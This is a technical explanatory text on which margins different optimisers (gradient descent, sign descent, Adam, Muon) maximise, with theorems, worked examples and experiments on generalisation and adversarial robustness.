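| Sharpness | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The plain margin was an unreliable guide on the training distribution and did better after the shift, but a score of 0.19 means ranking only about 60 per cent of pairs correctly if there are no ties. Most of the signal came from one architecture, Network in Network, which scored 0.44 on corrupted images, while the other two averaged about 0.07. Dividing the margin by the length of the weights, as the theory of normalised margins suggests, removed the signal.

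The relationship also depended on which setting varied. When only the weight decay changed, larger margins tended to go with larger gaps on clean images (a score of −0.22 for the inverse margin) but smaller gaps on corrupted ones (0.22). Using the relationship found on clean images to rank these networks for corrupted images would therefore tend to put them in the wrong order.

A network that fits its training data poorly can also have a small gap, so a small gap does not imply high accuracy. When Nakai and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy dropped from clean to altered images, the inverse margin's scores fell to 0.10 for corruptions and 0.16 for perturbations.

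## Do Adam and Muon maximise the same margin as gradient descent?

Adam and Muon usually do not maximise the same margin as gradient descent. Many optimisers move towards a large margin relative to their own measure of the size of the weights. Idealised Muon does this, and so does Adam if its learning rate falls fast enough. With a constant learning rate and more than two layers, no fixed measure describes the networks that Adam approaches. Whether a different margin improves test accuracy depends on the data.

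### One margin for each norm

Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Adam changes each weight in proportion to a running average of its gradient divided by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It takes a running average of the gradient matrix and sets all of that average's non-zero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) to 1.

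Gradient descent, sign descent and Muon without momentum are all forms of steepest descent. Of all steps of a given length in a chosen norm, steepest descent takes the one that lowers the loss fastest. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent. If the length of a step is the largest change to any weight, the best step changes every weight by the maximum, as sign descent does. If the length is the spectral norm, the best step has all its singular values at the maximum, which gives spectral descent, the idealised form of Muon. If the length is the sum of the absolute changes, the result is coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time and is closely related to boosting.

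In 2018, Gunasekar and co-authors proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, steepest descent approaches the largest margin relative to the norm that defines its steps. A single training example shows how the choice of norm changes the solution. Suppose the input is a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), labelled +1, and the score is the sum of each entry times its matching weight. Starting from zero weights, each method keeps moving in the direction of its first step.

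| Method | Rows of the weight matrix | Margin over Euclidean length | Margin over largest weight | Margin over spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3.16 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Spectral descent | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2.83 | 4 | 4 |

Each method's classifier has the largest margin under that method's own norm. The classifiers also disagree on some new inputs. For example, sign descent predicts −1 for the matrix with rows (1, −3) and (0, 1), while the other two methods predict +1.

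### Homogeneous networks

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended Lyu and Li's theorem for homogeneous networks from gradient flow to steepest descent in any norm, again with infinitely small steps. The conclusions are the same, except that the optimiser's norm replaces the Euclidean norm in the smoothed margin log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L and in the maximum-margin problem.

The proof that the smoothed margin never falls is simpler than Lyu and Li's. Let G be the fastest rate at which a move of unit speed can lower the loss. Steepest flow moves the weights at speed G, so ‖θ‖ grows at a rate of at most G and the loss falls at rate G². As in their proof, −θ·∇loss is at least L × loss × log(1/loss), and by the definition of G it is at most ‖θ‖G. Therefore

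d/dt log log(1/loss) = G²/(loss × log(1/loss)) ≥ LG/‖θ‖ ≥ L × d/dt log‖θ‖.

In proportion to its size, log(1/loss) grows at least as fast as ‖θ‖^L, so their ratio cannot fall.

Muon and Adam also use momentum, which this argument does not cover. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that Muon approaches a KKT point of the margin problem for the largest spectral norm of any layer, and that Adam approaches one for the largest absolute weight. People often use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for the other parameters. The relevant norm is then the larger of these two norms, after multiplying Muon's by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Changing either learning rate can therefore change which margin training maximises.

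These theorems require the learning rate to fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), where L is the number of layers (1/√t for two layers), but slowly enough that its sum is infinite. The gradient then changes so slowly, relative to its size, that the running averages track it closely, so Adam's ratio approaches +1 or −1 for every weight with a substantial gradient, as in sign descent. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the direction of the weights converges, that the network's output is a smooth function of its weights, and that Adam has no stability constant (a small number ε that normally prevents division by zero).

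The prediction was tested on two-layer networks that classified 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even, with a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8). Normalised gradient descent had the largest Euclidean margin, and Muon had the largest margin relative to the spectral norm of the weights. Adam and sign descent with momentum had the largest margins relative to the largest weight. The results were similar for ReLU networks, although their output is not smooth.

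### Adam with a constant learning rate

Constant or slowly falling learning rates are more common in practice. Gronich and Vardi later analysed rates proportional to t^α in *Watch Your Step* and found three regimes.

| Regime | Range of α | Range for three layers | What Adam maximises, in the KKT sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | below 1/L − 1 | below −0.67 | margin relative to the largest weight |
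| Intermediate | from 1/L − 1 to 1/L − 1/2 | −0.67 to −0.17 | the same, under an extra condition on the gradient |
| Fast | above 1/L − 1/2 | above −0.17 | a weighted Euclidean margin that differs between runs |

The extra condition is that the gradient's direction converges and each weight's share of the gradient stays fixed. A constant learning rate has α = 0, so it is in the fast regime whenever L > 2.

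How quickly the weights have to grow determines the boundary of the fast regime. In that regime, the loss shrinks roughly like β₂^(t/2) under any schedule, where β₂ controls how slowly old values fade from the average of squared gradients. With the usual β₂ = 0.999, the loss halves about every 1,400 steps. log(1/loss) therefore grows in proportion to t, so the weights grow like t^(1/L) and each update has size about t^(1/L − 1). Since the learning rate is t^α, Adam's ratio must shrink like t^(−ζ), where ζ = α + 1 − 1/L.

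The latest squared gradient is then about t^(−2ζ) times as large as the running average. If 2ζ is above 1, the sum of these ratios over all steps is finite, so late gradients hardly affect the relative sizes of the averages for different weights. Adam's denominators keep shrinking, but in fixed proportions, and from then on Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed multiplier on each weight's learning rate. With a constant learning rate, the ratio shrinks like t^(−4/3) for three layers, which gives a finite sum, and like 1/t for two layers, which gives an infinite one.

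The multipliers depend on gradients from earlier in training, and therefore on the starting weights. Gronich and Vardi construct an example with two training points, one of which ends with a margin above the minimum. That point would not affect the limit of gradient descent on a linear classifier, but under Adam its early gradients help set the multipliers. In this example, changing only the starting weights can make the limit vary continuously over a range of directions.

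They used this to prove that Adam has no universal margin in the fast regime. For linear networks with one unit per layer, they showed that, among functions of the weights with a mild smoothness property, only constant functions can replace ‖θ‖² in the maximum-margin problem for every data set and starting point. For deep linear networks of any width, they ruled out every non-constant convex function, which includes every squared norm. The proofs assume continuous time, the exponential loss and ε = 0.

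In experiments with three-layer ReLU networks and 1,024 MNIST images, the margin relative to the largest weight was highest when the learning-rate schedule used α = −0.7. The margin was small and falling with α = −0.1 and with a constant rate. If ε is positive, it eventually exceeds the shrinking gradient term in Adam's denominator, and Adam should then move towards the Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does. At the common setting of 10^(−8), ε had little effect for most of training. The schedules still ranked in the same order when training ended, either at a loss of 10^(−10) or after a million steps. For runs of ordinary length, the learning-rate schedule may therefore matter more than the eventual limit.

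### Muon as people run it

Computing exact singular values at every step is expensive, so practical Muon approximates the result. It divides the gradient matrix by its Euclidean length plus a constant ε = 10^(−7), then applies the polynomial

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

to the singular values five times, using only matrix multiplications. These are called Newton–Schulz iterations.

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this version of Muon loses its spectral bias on separable data. With a linear classifier, a fixed number of iterations and a positive ε, it approaches the same Euclidean maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. This happens because the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than ε. Dividing by ε then leaves singular values so small that the higher powers in p(s) are negligible, and each iteration multiplies them by 3.4445.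 Five iterations multiply them by about 485, so Muon takes gradient descent steps with a very large learning rate. The differences from exact gradient descent steps have a finite sum, so Muon's weights stay within a fixed distance of the weights from a gradient descent run while both grow without limit.

Ordinary training is far from this limit, because the gradient must first fall well below 10^(−7). For inputs of length 1, with the usual settings and no momentum, the theorem also requires a learning rate below 10^(−9), which is far smaller than practical values.

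Before that stage, practical Muon equalises the singular values only roughly. In the example above, the gradient's singular values are in the ratio 3 to 1. Five iterations turn the larger into about 0.75 and the smaller into about 1.13, so the weaker direction becomes the stronger one. Wu and colleagues show that with ε = 0 and a fixed number of iterations, Muon can approach a direction that maximises neither the Euclidean nor the spectral margin. They also show that Muon maximises the spectral margin if it uses the polynomial 1.5s − 0.5s³, whose iterations bring every singular value to 1, and if the number of iterations grows logarithmically during training.

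### When the spectral margin helps

Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, found that the arrangement of the noise can determine whether gradient descent or spectral descent generalises better. Each input is a matrix yS + λuvᵀ, where y is the true label and S is a signal common to all examples. They call the second term a shortcut, with random unit vectors u and v and strength λ. It differs between examples and is unrelated to the label, so it helps only with memorising. Shortcuts are "collapsed" if they all share the same direction v (up to sign) and "dispersed" if each has its own. In images, this would be like altering one pixel per image, either always in the same column or anywhere.

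The simulation used 100 training examples, and each label had a 45 per cent chance of being wrong. The signal had rank one and strength 1, λ was 125, and the shortcut vectors had up to 100,000 dimensions. Spectral descent and gradient descent both fitted every training label after one step and then continued for 300,000 steps. With collapsed shortcuts, spectral descent was nearly perfect on clean test data, while gradient descent was close to chance. With dispersed shortcuts, gradient descent was much better.

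A simplified calculation, which assumes that exactly 45 labels are wrong, reproduces this pattern. The table gives the signal's contribution to a new example's score, divided by the standard deviation of the shortcut's contribution. The last entry uses Braun and colleagues' formula for large samples.

| Shortcuts | Gradient descent, limit | Spectral descent, one step | Spectral descent, limit |
|---|---|---|---|
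| Collapsed | 0.02 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Dispersed | 6.4 | 80 | 0.25 |

A ratio of 2.5 means a test error of about 0.6 per cent, and a ratio of 0.25 means about 40 per cent.

With dispersed shortcuts, maximising the spectral margin nearly removes the signal. If the shortcuts are exactly orthogonal, a classifier with spectral norm 1 can memorise every example with a margin of 125, but no more. Adding a signal of strength a raises the margin of correctly labelled examples to 125 + a and lowers that of wrongly labelled ones to 125 − a, so the smallest margin is largest when a = 0. Randomly drawn shortcuts are slightly correlated, so a small signal remains.

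Collapsed shortcuts must share one singular value. The classifier can then memorise the wrong labels more strongly and the correct ones less strongly, because the signal makes up the difference for the correct ones. The signal has its own singular value, so raising the signal to full strength does not increase the spectral norm.

One step of spectral descent can beat the limit because it weights all examples equally and most labels are correct, so the signal enters at full strength. Later steps give more weight to the wrongly labelled examples, and with dispersed shortcuts the signal's relative strength falls from 1 to about 0.003. Gradient descent loses its advantage on dispersed shortcuts if λ² is far above D√n, where D is the shortcut dimension and n the number of examples. It then falls to chance, while spectral descent still generalises.

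These results could not have been predicted from the spectral margin alone, because many classifiers can have the same maximum margin. Suppose the only training input is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 0. Every diagonal weight matrix with diagonal entries 1 and c, for c between −1 and 1, has spectral norm 1 and the maximum margin of 2. Braun and colleagues therefore had to track how the relative weights of the training examples change during training to find which solution spectral descent converges to.

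### Learning features together

Spectral updates also change the order in which a network learns features. Gradient descent learns strong features before weak ones in simple linear networks, while spectral descent learns them all at the same rate. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue from this comparison, in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, that Muon lacks this form of simplicity bias.

One experiment trained networks on MNIST images with an added pixel whose position revealed the digit, then tested them on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because SGD learned the digits first. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

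Learning features one at a time can also help a network find structure that several tasks share. In another experiment, seven input sources each encoded the same four numbers in their own way, and a linear network had to translate them for seven outputs. Training covered 14 of the 49 source-output pairs. The networks trained with SGD and with spectral descent both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the SGD network worked on the other 35 pairs.

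Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a two-layer transformer that learned to count round a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could count in steps of −2, which it had not been trained on, almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon it did poorly on steps of −2. These tasks are small and artificial, and Dragutinović and colleagues did not test whether the same happens at scale.

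Muon did better in larger experiments. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Muon had the highest average accuracy with both a vision transformer (ViT-S) and a convolutional network (ResNet-18), although SGD did slightly better on blur and digital corruptions with ResNet-18. Language models of 124 and 354 million parameters were also more robust to typing errors when trained with Muon than with Adam.

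To compare margins, Ruan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of each layer. At the last layer of ViT-S, the average margin on corrupted images was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. These are raw margins on the test images, so they partly reflect the difference in accuracy and do not explain it.

Muon's features also varied in more directions. Their effective rank, which estimates the number of directions in use, averaged 6.9 across the layers of ViT-S, compared with 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. But variety alone cannot explain performance, because Adam did better than SGD on corrupted images and new tasks with the same transformer.

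Ruan and colleagues proved that, in a one-layer model, Muon without momentum produces a larger average margin than Adam at the same training loss. Its average margin is also larger than gradient descent's unless the loss is extremely small. The maximum-margin theorems describe training at extremely small losses, so this advantage is separate from the margin that Muon approaches in the limit.

### Matching the optimiser to the attack

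The proofs that some maximum-margin networks are fragile concern the Euclidean margin. Gronich and Vardi leave open what their results for Adam and Muon mean for robustness. More is known about adversarial training that uses the worst permitted perturbation of each input.

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied attacks that may change every coordinate by up to ε, and so reduce a linear classifier's margins by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the data allow a robust classifier, adversarial training with steepest flow approaches the direction that solves

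minimise ‖w‖ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where ‖w‖ is the optimiser's own norm. Coordinate descent matches this attack because its norm is ‖w‖₁. Gradient descent keeps the Euclidean length small, which can still leave ‖w‖₁ large.

Their generalisation bounds show when this should matter. The attack adds a term proportional to ε‖w*‖₁ to the bound for coordinate descent and ε√d‖w*‖₂ to the one for gradient descent, where w* is the true weight vector in d dimensions and ‖w*‖₂ is its Euclidean length. If d = 512 and w* has four weights of 1 and the rest are zero, these quantities are 4ε and about 45ε. If all 512 weights are 1, both are 512ε.

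The simulations showed a larger effect than the bounds suggest. With dense weights and inputs in 512 dimensions, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well under ordinary training. Under adversarial training with few examples, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. But a mismatch is not always harmful. In some settings with dense true weights and sparse inputs, coordinate descent had no advantage. At the largest perturbation that the data allow, every norm gives the same classifier.

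Changing the architecture can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. If each weight is written as u² − v² and gradient descent trains u and v, keeping the sum of their squares small also keeps ‖w‖₁ small. In Tsilivis and colleagues' simulations, training u and v also generalised much better under attack than training w directly, although both versions can express the same linear classifiers.

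For neural networks, the right match is harder to predict. Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart, using 250 images and perturbations of up to 0.2 per pixel. Sign descent's robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher than gradient descent's, although both methods reached 100 per cent robust training accuracy. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its lead grew with fewer examples and larger perturbations.
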